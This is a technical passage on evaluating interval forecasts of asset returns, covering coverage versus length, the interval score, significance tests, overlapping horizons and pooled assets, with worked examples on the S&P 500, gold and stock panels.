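Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, use a game to derive the rule that a forecaster should aim for exactly the nominal coverage with the shortest possible interval. The forecaster wants short intervals but is penalized for each percentage point of coverage below the nominal level and rewarded for each point above it. An opponent sets the rate of penalty or reward anywhere from zero to infinity. The opponent chooses an infinite rate if coverage is too low and a rate of zero if it is too high, so extra coverage brings no reward.

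An infinite penalty for falling short of the target coverage is unreasonable in practice. The rule cannot rank two methods that both fall short, even if one has 94.9% coverage and the other has 60%.

Measured coverage is also only an estimate. On the S&P 500, a method needed 1,376 hits on 1,448 dates to reach 95%, and GARCH with Student-t errors had 1,375. A forecaster who strictly required 95% coverage would therefore reject GARCH and choose conformalized quantile regression, which had 1,377 hits and intervals averaging 5.18 points. With one more hit, GARCH would have been chosen instead, because its intervals were shorter, averaging 4.61 points.

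A more lenient forecaster could discard only methods whose coverage is significantly below 95%. This favours methods that undercover slightly. For normal returns, an interval with 93% coverage is 7.6% shorter than one with 95%, and with 250 dates Kupiec's test fails to reject it about 70% of the time. A shorter backtest makes rejection even less likely.

### Putting a price on coverage

The simplest way to compare the two forecasts is to give length a finite weight relative to coverage. Suppose the loss on each date is λ times the interval's length, minus 1 if the return falls inside. However, *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation* (Casella, Hwang and Robert, 1993) showed that losses that are linear in length and coverage can lead to paradoxical choices.

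The loss rewards forecasters for giving up coverage when risk is highest. In the two-state market from the first section, with λ = 0.103, the ideal 90% interval has the lowest expected loss on calm days, when volatility is 1%. On turbulent days, when volatility is 2%, the interval with the lowest expected loss covers only 75% of returns. If volatility rose above 3.9%, the best forecast under this loss would be a single point, which has no length and almost never contains the return.

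Casella and colleagues replace length with a quantity that levels off as the interval grows, such as length/(length + λ). This can prevent the best interval from collapsing to a point, but its coverage still depends on λ.

Askanazi and colleagues consider another adjustment, which adds a penalty equal to a fixed percentage of the interval's length for each percentage point of missing coverage. A rate of 1% per point is too low. For normal returns, reducing coverage from 95% to 94% shortens the interval by about 4%, so a forecaster would gain by undercovering. For a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the same change shortens it by about 5.5%. The rate has to exceed this percentage reduction in length, which depends on the unknown distribution of returns.

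Their general argument starts from a researcher who receives two long series of intervals. The researcher knows the nominal level of both, but not which quantiles the forecasters were aiming for. A good loss function for this researcher should meet two requirements:

- It should trade length against coverage without falling into Casella's paradox, and its expected value should be lowest for the shortest interval with correct coverage.
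- The researcher should be able to compute it without knowing the true distribution or the quantiles behind the intervals.

For a distribution with a single peak, the shortest interval with a given coverage usually has the same density at both limits. If the density were higher at the upper limit than at the lower one, moving both limits slightly upwards would increase coverage without adding length. Any smooth loss that depends only on length and on whether the return falls inside the interval also leads to limits with equal density. But the interval's coverage depends on the loss function's parameters, and the parameters that give 90% coverage depend on the true distribution, so they have to change when the shape of that distribution changes over time.

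Askanazi and colleagues conclude that the problem is difficult and perhaps unsolvable, and that forecasters might do better to replace intervals with density forecasts. A density forecast assigns a probability density to every possible return. Its log predictive score is the logarithm of the density at the return that occurred, and higher scores are better. On a day with a return of zero, a mean-zero normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1% scores −0.92, and one with a standard deviation of 2% scores −1.61. After a 3% fall, the scores are −5.42 and −2.74. Forecasting the true density gives the best expected score, whatever its shape.

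Density forecasts contain more information than intervals, but not every method produces them, and many users need only a range. A GARCH model with an assumed error distribution gives a full density, whereas a conformal method run at one nominal level gives only two limits.

### The interval score

Intervals become comparable if the forecasters know in advance which interval they have to report. At a nominal level of 1−α, the usual request is for the range between the α/2 and 1−α/2 quantiles, which leaves equal probability in each tail. For this range, the standard measure is the interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972:

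interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the return falls outside)

The second term is zero when the return falls inside the interval. At the 90% level, each percentage point outside the interval adds 20 points to the score, and at the 95% level it adds 40. Lower scores are better.

The toy backtest from the second section includes an example of each case. On date 1, the interval ran from −1.6% to +1.8% and the return was +0.4%. This was a hit, so the score is just the interval's length, 3.4. On date 2, the interval ran from −1.5% to +1.7% and the return was −2.1%, which is 0.6 points below the lower limit, so the score is 3.2 + 20 × 0.6 = 15.2. If the return had been −15%, the score would have been 273.2. Over all five dates, the average score is 6.4, of which 4.0 is length and 2.4 is penalty.

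The true quantiles minimise the expected score because of a balance at each limit. Suppose the forecaster raises the upper limit by a small amount ε. This adds ε to the length on every date. It reduces the penalty by (2/α) × ε whenever the return is above the limit, which happens with probability 1 − F(U), where F is the true distribution function. The change in the expected score is therefore

ε × [ 1 − (2/α) × (1 − F(U)) ].

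Raising the upper limit improves the average score if more than α/2 of the probability lies above it, and lowering it helps if less than α/2 does. The score is therefore best when exactly α/2 lies above the limit. For a 90% interval, if returns exceed the limit 8% of the time, adding 0.01 points of length reduces the average penalty by about 0.016 points. If they exceed it 3% of the time, the same addition reduces the penalty by only 0.006 points, which is less than the added length. The same reasoning places the lower limit at the α/2 quantile. Askanazi and colleagues credit the formal result to a 2007 article by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery.

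This argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution. It also applies to each date separately, given what the forecaster knows then, so the ideal interval has the lowest expected score in both calm and turbulent markets. The next table compares three ways to reach 90% average coverage in the two-state market.

| Method | Length, calm days | Length, turbulent days | Average length | Expected interval score |
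|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal interval | 3.29 | 6.58 | 4.93 | 6.19 |
| Shortest average length | 3.77 | 5.89 | 4.83 | 6.31 |
| Fixed range | 5.23 | 5.23 | 5.23 | 7.05 |

The second method would win under the usual rule, although it covers only 85.9% of returns on turbulent days. Under the interval score it does worse than the ideal interval, because its added penalties on those days exceed the 0.69-point reduction in length.

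Small errors in coverage raise the expected score only slightly, so a method just below its nominal level gets a slightly worse score but is not disqualified. For normal returns and a nominal level of 95%, an interval with 93% coverage has an expected score 1.2% above the minimum. Large errors raise the score much more. At the 90% level, halving the correct length raises the expected score by 52%, and doubling it raises the score by 60%.

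Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, call a score consistent if a forecaster minimises its expected value by reporting the requested interval. Many consistent scores exist for the range between two quantiles, because applying any increasing function to the returns and limits before computing the penalties gives another consistent score. The ideal interval has the lowest expected score under all of them, but two consistent scores can rank imperfect methods differently.

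Brehmer and Gneiting show that two mild further requirements leave only the interval score and its equivalents. Adding the same constant to the return and both limits must not change the score, and misses above and below must count equally. Equivalent scores differ only by a positive factor and by terms that do not depend on the forecast. Brehmer and Gneiting see this result as support for recent forecasting competitions, several of which used versions of the interval score.

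### Why the shortest interval is harder to score

The interval score does not meet the first requirement of Askanazi and colleagues because it can rank the shortest interval with correct coverage below one that is both longer and miscalibrated. This can happen when the distribution is skewed, since the shortest interval then differs from the range between the two quantiles.

The example uses a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has a density that is highest at 0 and falls steadily. The nominal level is 75%, so the penalty rate is 8.

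| Interval | Length | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest: 0 to 0.129 | 0.13 | 75% | 0.29 |
| Between quantiles: 0.013 to 0.188 | 0.17 | 75% | 0.26 |
| Miscalibrated: 0.023 to 0.214 | 0.19 | 70% | 0.26 |

The last two scores are equal when rounded to two decimals, but the range between the quantiles is slightly better, at 0.255 against 0.262. The shortest interval scores worst because all its misses are on the high side. Outcomes exceed its upper limit 25% of the time, twice the score's target of 12.5%.

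This ranking is wrong for someone who asked for the shortest interval. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, for many classes of distributions, no other score can fix it. They use an example from earlier work to show why. Suppose an outcome has a 90% chance of falling between 0 and 1 and a 10% chance of falling between 2 and 5, spread evenly within each range. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 1. In a second distribution, the 90% is spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the shortest interval runs from 0 to 2.

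In a mixture of the two distributions with a weight of 99% on the first, the interval from 0 to 1 contains only 89.55% of outcomes. To reach 90%, the forecaster has to extend it to 2, however small the weight on the second distribution. The shortest 90% interval therefore doubles in length after an arbitrarily small change in the distribution. An expected score cannot jump in this way, because under a mixture it is the weighted average of the expected scores under the two distributions. If the interval from 0 to 1 scores strictly better than the interval from 0 to 2 under the first distribution, it still scores better when the weight on the second is tiny, even though it then contains less than 90% of outcomes.

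The proof for more general classes uses distributions with gaps, where outcomes in some range beside the interval have zero probability. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a consistent score exists when every outcome has positive density, as in mixtures of normal distributions. Such mixtures are common models of returns, so the impossibility result does not settle the question for finance.

If every forecaster must issue an interval of the same length and tries to cover as many returns as possible, the share of returns covered is a consistent score, and for broad classes of distributions it is essentially the only one. No consistent score exists when forecasters are instead asked for any interval with 90% coverage.

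Brehmer and Gneiting therefore recommend asking for the range between quantiles. Another advantage of this range is that converting its limits from a log return to tomorrow's price gives the range between the same quantiles of the price. The shortest interval for the log return generally does not convert into the shortest interval for the price. When returns are skewed, the range between quantiles is somewhat longer than the shortest interval, but the two are identical when returns are symmetric with a single peak.

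### Shorter intervals through random empty ones

A method can also look better on average coverage and length without using any better information. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* illustrates this with two doctors who estimate recovery times. Past data show that 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells a random three-quarters of patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 to 0 years". Both cover 60% of patients on average, but Bob's average interval is 3.75 years long, compared with 4 years for Alice's.

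Alice's intervals are four years long and cover 60% of patients. Bob gives three quarters of his patients a five-year interval with 80% coverage, so he also covers 0.75 × 80% = 60% of patients, with an average length of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years. His intervals are shorter on average, but he tells the other quarter of his patients that they will recover at once, and a patient who asks twice may get two different answers.

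The general version issues an empty or single-point interval with probability 1 − p, and otherwise an interval with the higher coverage (1−α)/p. Average coverage stays at 1−α. If G(u) is the average length needed for coverage u, the trick shortens the average whenever

p × G( (1−α)/p ) < G(1−α).

Equivalently, length divided by coverage must be lower at the higher level. In the doctors' case, the ratio falls from 4/0.6 = 6.67 to 5/0.8 = 6.25, so the trick works.

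With normally distributed forecast errors, mixing wide intervals with single points never shortens the average length at a given coverage, because each gain in coverage requires more extra length further into the tails. For a standard deviation of 1%, the ratio of length to coverage is 3.29/0.90 = 3.66 at the 90% level and 3.92/0.95 = 4.13 at 95%. Issuing 95% intervals on 94.7% of dates and single points on the others would give 90% coverage with an average length of 3.71 percentage points, which is 13% longer than issuing 90% intervals on every date.

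The trick works better when the point forecast is badly off-centre. The paper added a bias to the outcomes in ten regression data sets, then applied the trick to standard conformal intervals. Average length fell on nine of the ten, with coverage close to 90% throughout. On bicycle-hire data with a bias of 10 units, average length fell from 20.46 to 19.59. A symmetric interval around a forecast that is 10 units off must extend about 10 units each way before it contains many outcomes, and a little more length then adds a lot of coverage. Forecasts of daily returns rarely have a bias that is large relative to volatility, so the trick is less likely to work there.

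The interval score penalizes issuing single points on some dates, even when this shortens the average interval. In one of the paper's examples, the absolute error is at most 1, and the probability that it is no larger than r is r². Issuing single points on 5% of dates shortens the average 90% interval by 2.5%, from 1.90 to 1.85. But if errors are equally likely in both directions, the expected interval score rises from 1.95 to 2.53, because almost every outcome on those dates misses the single point and incurs the full penalty.

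To detect such randomness directly, the paper proposes a measure called interval stability:

interval stability = average over inputs of the variance of length across repeated runs

The data stay the same between runs, so only the method's random numbers can change the length. Despite the name, a higher value means less stable intervals. Alice's value is 0, and Bob's is 0.75 × 0.25 × 5² = 4.69 squared years.

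A method can have a positive value without exploiting the trick. A conformal method that retrained its model of local volatility on each run also had positive values on all ten data sets, and on two of them its average value was higher than the trick's. Nor does a value of zero rule out the flaw, because a forecaster who issued a single point on every twentieth date would have perfectly stable intervals by this measure, but with the same flaw as random intervals.

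### Scores on the S&P 500 and gold

The full-sample results for the S&P 500 show that average coverage can hide a lot. The table splits the average interval score into length and penalty. Dividing the penalty by 40 and by the share of misses gives how far missed returns fell outside the interval, on average. All figures except coverage are in percentage points.

| Method | Average coverage | Average length | Average penalty | Interval score | Average distance of a miss |
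|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 95.2% | 5.21 | 1.91 | 7.12 | 1.00 |
| GARCH with Student-t errors | 95.0% | 4.61 | 1.54 | 6.14 | 0.76 |
| Filtered historical simulation | 94.7% | 4.49 | 1.50 | 5.99 | 0.71 |
| RiskMetrics | 94.3% | 4.48 | 1.93 | 6.40 | 0.85 |
| Historical simulation | 93.2% | 5.07 | 3.60 | 8.67 | 1.32 |
| Quantile regression alone | 83.8% | 3.16 | 6.56 | 9.72 | 1.01 |

TCP had four more hits than GARCH with Student-t errors, a difference too small to matter. TCP's intervals were 0.60 points longer, and the returns it missed fell further outside them, so GARCH did better on both parts of the score. Historical simulation had slightly shorter intervals than TCP but 30 more misses, and those misses were larger. Length and coverage, considered separately, don't settle which of these two is better, but TCP's score was clearly better.

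RiskMetrics had the shortest intervals of the five methods with coverage above 90%. A lenient forecaster would have chosen it, since its coverage was not significantly below 95%. But the intervals from filtered historical simulation were only 0.02 points longer on average, and that method scored 0.41 points better.

The turbulent months from February to April 2020 account for 38% of the gap between TCP and GARCH but under 4% of the dates. GARCH still scored better on the remaining dates, with 5.63 against 6.25.

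Gold is the harder case because the two criteria conflict. GARCH's coverage of 92.9% is 3.7 standard errors below the nominal level, while TCP's 94.3% differs from it by an amount that chance could explain. A forecaster who requires a forecast to pass a coverage test would therefore choose TCP. But GARCH had the better interval score, 6.04 against 6.32, because its intervals were 0.80 points shorter, which more than offset its 0.51 points of additional penalties.

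GARCH scored better than TCP on gold, but its intervals were still too short. Moving both limits outwards by 0.01 points on every date would have improved its score, adding 0.020 points to the average length but saving about 0.028 in penalties. A coverage test checks whether a method meets its stated probability, and a method can fail that test and still be the better of two. A bank that must meet a coverage requirement has a reason to prefer TCP here, but only because the requirement penalizes misses more heavily than the interval score does.

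Across all thirteen series, the ranking by score differed greatly from the ranking by coverage. Aich and colleagues ranked twelve procedures, including two only as controls, by interval score on each series. GARCH with Student-t errors had the best average rank, 2.2. RiskMetrics and historical simulation both missed their target coverage by about 1.5 percentage points on average, but RiskMetrics had an average rank of 2.8 and historical simulation 7.7. TCP had more accurate coverage than either, but its average rank was 6.5.

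### Testing a difference in scores

A difference between two average scores may be due to chance. The Diebold–Mariano test, from a 1995 article by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, compares it with its standard error. For methods A and B scored on the same P dates:

1. Compute the difference on each date, d_t = score of A − score of B.
2. Take the average difference, d̄.
3. Estimate the covariances γ_s between differences s dates apart, up to a maximum lag K.
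4. Compute the standard error, √{ (1/P) × [ γ_0 + 2 Σ (1 − s/(K+1)) γ_s ] }, with the sum running from s = 1 to K.
5. Divide d̄ by the standard error. If the two methods have equal expected scores, the ratio is approximately standard normal in large samples.

A ratio above 1.96 favours B at the 5% level, and one below −1.96 favours A. The average difference between TCP and GARCH on the S&P 500, for example, is 0.97 points. Suppose the daily differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 1,448 independent dates, the standard error is 0.26 and the ratio is 3.7. If clustering in turbulent periods multiplies the variance of the average by four, the standard error doubles and the ratio falls to 1.8, which is not significant.

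The same test works for any series of scores from matched dates. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) uses it to compare intervals based on past forecast errors with intervals from histograms that professional forecasters submit to a US survey. The histogram intervals had markedly higher interval scores. The paper tests each forecast horizon separately to stay close to the test's standard setting.

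Aich and colleagues compared TCP with four volatility models on each of the thirteen series, which makes 52 tests. The fourth model, GARCH-EVT, takes its lower limit from an extreme-value distribution fitted to the largest standardised losses. The volatility model was significantly better at the 5% level in 42 tests, and TCP in none. GARCH with Student-t errors and RiskMetrics were each better on 11 series, and the other two models on 10 each. Compared with plain historical simulation, TCP was significantly better on two series and significantly worse on two, with no significant difference on the other nine.

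The paper does not adjust these results for the number of tests. If TCP and the volatility models had equal expected scores on every series, about 2.6 of the 52 tests would be significant by chance. If the tests were also independent, the probability of at least one false finding would be 93%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment, divides the 5% level by 52, so each comparison would need a ratio above 3.3 instead of 1.96 to be significant. Some of the 42 results would probably fail this test.

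Chance alone is nevertheless a poor explanation for the 42 significant results that favour the volatility models. Because these models resemble one another and many of the series move together, one lucky episode could produce many significant results. But if expected scores were equal, an average of 1.3 tests would wrongly favour the volatility models, however strongly the tests were correlated. The probability of 42 or more such results would therefore be at most 1.3/42, or 3.1%, provided that each test has the correct error rate. This bound does not identify which individual series show a real difference.

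The ten tests without a significant result do not show that the methods are equally good. For the euro–dollar exchange rate, TCP had a slightly better average score than two of the volatility models, 2.533 against 2.538 for GARCH-EVT and 2.544 for filtered historical simulation. Differences this small could be reversed in another sample.

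## What changes with longer horizons and many assets?

Longer horizons and additional assets both make a backtest look more informative than it is. Forecasting a range for the 20-day return every trading day produces almost as many outcomes as a one-day backtest, and adding assets multiplies the count, but many of these outcomes depend on the same market moves.

### Overlapping horizons

An h-day log return is the sum of h daily log returns. With h = 20, the outcomes of Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts share 19 daily returns. A one-day crash falls within the horizons of 20 consecutive forecasts and can turn all of them into misses.

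If daily returns are independent with constant volatility, h-day returns that start s days apart have a correlation of 1 − s/h. Hits are less correlated than the returns. For normal returns and a nominal level of 90%, the correlation between hits is roughly 0.64 times the squared correlation between returns, unless the returns are almost perfectly correlated. With h = 20, returns that start ten days apart have a correlation of 0.50, and their hits have a correlation of 0.16. Hits at least h days apart are uncorrelated if conditional coverage is correct, because the forecaster already knows the earlier outcome when issuing the later interval.

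Under these assumptions, the correlations between hits add up to about 0.47h over all lags, so the effective sample size is the number of forecasts divided by 0.47h. The table applies this to ten years of data (2,520 trading days) at the 90% level and gives the standard errors of average coverage in percentage points.

| | h = 20 | h = 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts issued daily | 2,501 | 2,391 |
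| Non-overlapping outcomes | 126 | 19 |
| Effective number of outcomes, all forecasts | about 260 | about 40 |
| Standard error if hits were independent | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Standard error, non-overlapping outcomes | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| Standard error, all forecasts | 1.9 | 4.8 |

At the half-year horizon, ten years of daily forecasts cover only 20 non-overlapping periods, which are barely enough to distinguish a true coverage of 80% from one of 90%. Long spells of high or low volatility can further reduce the effective number of independent observations if the intervals do not adjust to them.

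### Separate outcomes or corrected errors

The forecaster can keep only every h-th forecast, so that no two outcomes share a day. Kupiec's test then applies without modification. This loses about half of the information, and the result depends on the starting day. With h = 20 there are 20 possible starting days, and reporting the one with the most favourable result is another form of search.

The alternative is to use every forecast and correct the standard error for the overlap. *Backtesting Risk Measures for Digital Assets* (2026), a paper from the trading-technology company Talos, does this for one-day risk forecasts updated hourly. Consecutive forecasts share 23 of their 24 hours, and the paper treats a correction for serial dependence as essential.

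The correction has to cover lags up to h − 1 days, but the usual rule again gives too few, only eight for each of the two series in the table. At h = 130, a Newey–West correction with eight lags would leave the standard error too small by a factor of nearly three. Using all 129 lags would capture about three-quarters of the variance if the forecaster knew the correlations, but ten years contain only 19 separate half-years from which to estimate them.

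Correcting the errors is usually worthwhile for monthly returns, but for half-yearly returns it is better to use a longer history, if the market's distant past is still relevant.

### The S&P 500 over 20 to 130 days

In *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, Chudý and colleagues used 23,535 daily returns on the S&P 500 from 1926 to 2014. They forecast the average daily return over the next 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 or 130 days, calculated as the return over the whole period divided by the number of days. Each forecast used the latest 260 days, a sample size they chose to resemble the 272 quarters of US economic data since the Second World War. They scored only non-overlapping outcomes, of which there were 1,163 at 20 days. The paper reports 178 at 130 days, but its coverage figures match 179.

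They compared three families of methods:

- **Resampling and normal-theory intervals.** These adapt a 2010 proposal by Zhou and colleagues. The block bootstrap joins randomly chosen runs of past returns into artificial histories and takes smoothed quantiles of their h-day averages. The normal-theory version divides an estimate of the long-run standard deviation by √h and multiplies it by a Student-t quantile.
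- **Müller and Watson's intervals.** This 2016 method summarises the window by 12 slow-moving waves, which filter out short-term noise. The naive version assumes that returns have no long-lasting persistence. The Bayesian version averages over many possible degrees of persistence, and the robust version widens the interval until coverage is adequate for all of them.
- **Model-based bootstrap.** The forecaster fits a time-series model, with or without GARCH, and simulates future returns. The model can describe either daily returns or their rolling h-day averages.

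The next table gives the main results of Chudý and colleagues at a nominal level of 90%. As before, relative width is the median interval length relative to the range of the middle 90% of outcomes.

| Method | Coverage, 20 days | Coverage, 60 days | Coverage, 130 days | Relative width, 20 days | Relative width, 130 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block bootstrap | 89.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
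| Normal theory | 87.7% | 85.5% | 78.2% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Müller–Watson, naive | 86.1% | 92.3% | 84.9% | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Müller–Watson, Bayesian | 88.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0.92 | 1.19 |
| Müller–Watson, robust | 92.0% | 94.8% | 96.1% | 1.06 | 1.43 |
| Model bootstrap, rolling averages | 85.1% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Model bootstrap, daily returns | 82.5% | 72.1% | 62.6% | 0.86 | 0.57 |

With 179 outcomes, the standard error at 90% coverage is 2.2 percentage points, so the block bootstrap's 81.6% is nearly four standard errors too low. The Bayesian version's 93.3% could be due to chance, but the difference between the two methods is too large to attribute to chance. The block bootstrap missed 33 times and the Bayesian version 12 times. If they never missed on the same date, the paired test statistic is 21/√45, or 3.1, and any shared misses would make it larger.

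The model-based bootstrap did worst, even though Chudý and colleagues ran it with and without GARCH and reported whichever version had the better coverage.

Part of the decline in coverage at long horizons probably comes from error in estimating the mean. The average return over the next h days differs from the window's average because future returns vary and because the window's average is an estimate. For independent returns with variance σ², these two sources contribute σ²/h and σ²/260 to the variance of the forecast error. The block bootstrap and normal-theory intervals allow only for the first. The second adds 8% to the variance at 20 days but 50% at 130 days. For normal returns with known volatility, omitting it would reduce coverage to 88.7% at 20 days and 82.1% at 130 days, close to the block bootstrap's results. At 60 days the same calculation gives 86.2%, somewhat below the 88.9%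 observed. Müller and Watson's intervals include both sources.

Overlap is also a problem inside the estimation window. A window of 260 days contains 131 130-day averages, but only two that share no days. Zhou and colleagues' original method takes quantiles of the overlapping averages directly. In a simulation with 10,000 trials and moderately persistent data, its coverage fell from 85% at 20 days to 48% at 130 days. Resampling and smoothing raised coverage at 130 days to 78%.

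### What a median length hides

Using the median interval length keeps a few very long intervals from the 1930s or 2008 from dominating the result, but those intervals matter most in a crisis. Suppose volatility is 1% in 70% of periods and 2% in the rest, and the forecaster knows which is coming. The ideal 90% intervals are 3.29 and 6.58 percentage points long, with a median of 3.29. A forecaster who issued the 3.29-point interval in every period would have the same median length, but coverage would fall to 59% in the more volatile periods and 81% overall.

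Intervals that follow volatility can also have a low relative width, as the results for squared returns and interest rates showed. In this example, the middle 90% of all outcomes span 4.41 points, so even the ideal intervals have a relative width of 0.75. The block bootstrap's relative width at 130 days is close to that, at 0.77, so only its coverage shows that its intervals were too short.

### Coverage pooled over correlated assets

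Averaging coverage over N assets reduces the standard error much less than the number of outcomes suggests. Let each asset's interval contain its return with probability p, and let the hits of any two assets on the same date have correlation ρ. The number of hits on that date has a variance made up of N terms equal to p(1−p) and N(N−1) covariances equal to ρp(1−p). Dividing by N², and averaging over P independent dates, gives

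variance of pooled coverage = p(1−p)/(NP) × [1 + (N−1)ρ]

The effective number of assets is therefore N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]. For 90 assets and ρ = 0.1, it is 90/9.9, or about 9. Adding assets cannot raise it above 1/ρ, which is 10 here, so even 4,000 assets would carry hardly more information than 90. For normal returns at the 90% level, a modest correlation of 0.1 between hits corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 between returns. Market-wide jumps in volatility can raise the correlation between hits further.

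Overlapping horizons make this worse. Daily forecasts of 20-day returns for ninety assets produce about 225,000 outcomes in ten years. With normal returns and the same correlation, these are statistically equivalent to fewer than 2,000 independent outcomes.

The forecaster can avoid estimating ρ by computing the share of assets with a hit on each date and treating these shares as a single time series. The standard error of their average then accounts for the correlation between assets, but it still needs a correction for any dependence between dates.

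### Ninety US stocks

Barigozzi and Hallin evaluated their factor model against a separate GARCH model for each of 90 S&P 100 stocks over 1,948 days, from January 2006 to September 2013. They fitted the factor model to all data since January 2000 and took the interval's shape from the latest 252 scaled shocks. The table shows averages over the stocks, with lengths in percentage points.

| Method | Coverage at 90% | Average length | Coverage at 95% | Average length |
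|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 90.1% | 6.19 | 94.5% | 7.77 |
| Separate GARCH models | 89.7% | 6.08 | 94.6% | 7.63 |

If all 175,320 outcomes were independent, the standard error of each 90% figure would be 0.07 percentage points. With ρ = 0.1, it is 0.23 points, so neither method's average differs significantly from 90%.

Barigozzi and Hallin judge their factor model slightly better, but warn that correlation between stocks makes the averages "somewhat misleading". Their stronger evidence is a paired test on each stock. At the 90% level, the factor model had significantly more hits on 41 stocks and GARCH on 11; chance alone would produce about 4.5 in each direction. At the 95% level, the counts were 18 and 11.

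The factor model's higher coverage at the 90% level may, however, come from its longer intervals. They were 1.9% longer on average, which alone would add roughly half a percentage point of coverage, about as much as the observed difference. At the 95% level, GARCH was marginally closer to the target with shorter intervals. The factor model also applies an adjustable minimum size to shocks before taking logarithms, and these results use the minimum that performed best at high nominal levels in the same data. The averages therefore give little reason to prefer either method.

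The average coverage of 90.1% is close to the 90% target, but it also hides differences between stocks. In two-sided tests at the 5% level, 23 of the 90 stocks had coverage significantly different from 90%. One-sided tests found coverage too low on 12 stocks and too high on 19, and these errors largely cancelled in the average. The first-order test rejected independence of the misses on 32 stocks.

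Correlation between stocks makes such counts hard to interpret. By the bound used in the comparison of TCP with the volatility models, 23 or more rejections could occur up to 20% of the time even if every stock's coverage were correct. Barigozzi and Hallin find no rejections after correcting for multiple testing. Even so, a single market-wide shock would probably push most stocks in the same direction, so it does not easily explain significant errors in both directions.

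### Johannesburg stocks and crypto-assets

Kyakutwika and Bartlett (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting of Stock Returns on the JSE*, forecast 40 stocks on the Johannesburg exchange over 873 days from January 2019 to June 2022. Their model links each stock's return to that of one other stock on the same day. Average coverage across the stocks was as follows:

| Nominal level | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
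|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 60.4% | 86.0% | 92.6% | 95.7% | 98.4% |

The intervals contain too many returns at the lower levels and slightly too few at 99%. Heavy tails would produce this pattern, because the intervals use normal multipliers. Coverage at 95% is nearly correct, so an evaluator who checked only that level would miss the pattern.

With ρ = 0.1, the 40 stocks provide about as much information as eight independent ones, and the standard error at the 90% level is about 0.36 points. The excess of 2.6 points is therefore unlikely to be chance, unless the misses were strongly clustered in time. Coverage also differed between stocks. At the 90% level, it was 90.8% for the technology company Naspers, within one single-stock standard error of the target, and 94.3% for the telecoms company MTN, more than four standard errors above it.

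Kyakutwika and Bartlett prefer coverage above the target to coverage the same amount below it. They do not report interval lengths alongside coverage, so their results cannot show how much longer the intervals had to be to achieve the extra coverage.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference for computing Market Risk Measures*, Fantazzini (2024) tests four adaptive conformal methods on about 4,000 crypto-assets and compares them with GARCH models and with models based on each day's price range. Two of the conformal methods gave precise value-at-risk estimates at every probability level examined. The other two did well in the extreme tails but were too cautious at less extreme levels. The conclusions held when Fantazzini varied the assets' market value, the length of their price histories and the method of forecasting the average return.

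Testing a method on thousands of assets helps show whether it works on small, thinly traded ones as well as on Bitcoin. It improves precision much less, because 4,000 assets that fall together provide few independent tests of a market-wide crash.

Testing many assets also exposes practical failures. Fantazzini found that the price-range models, and to a lesser extent GARCH, had trouble with numerical convergence and structural breaks. Dropping the assets on which a model fails affects the comparison because it leaves that model with only the easier series, so the evaluator should report the number of failures and specify a fallback forecast in advance.

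Fantazzini studied individual tail limits rather than whole intervals. The conformal methods build a symmetric range around a point forecast, and the study uses the lower end as the value-at-risk estimate, assigning it half of the total miss probability. This is accurate only if misses are equally likely on both sides. An average over thousands of assets could hide a failure of that assumption if losses beyond the limit are too frequent for some assets and too rare for others.

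### Lengths on different scales

Unlike coverage, interval length is not on the same scale for every asset, so the most volatile assets dominate an average of raw lengths. In Aich and colleagues' data, GARCH intervals averaged 4.6 percentage points for the S&P 500 and 16.6 for Bitcoin. Suppose another method's intervals are 20% longer on the S&P 500 and 10% shorter on Bitcoin. Its average over the two assets is 10.2 points, against 10.6 for GARCH, even though its proportional increase in length on the S&P 500 is twice its reduction on Bitcoin.

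Dividing each interval's length by the asset's volatility, measured before the evaluation period, puts the assets on a comparable scale. To compare two methods, the forecaster can instead take the ratio of their average lengths on each asset. But if these ratios are simply averaged across assets, the conclusion can depend on which method is in the denominator. If one method's intervals are 20% shorter than a rival's on one asset and 25% longer on another, the ratios are 0.80 and 1.25, with an average of 1.025. Reversing the comparison gives the same two ratios and the same average, so each method appears 2.5% longer than the other. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios correctly shows no difference in either direction.
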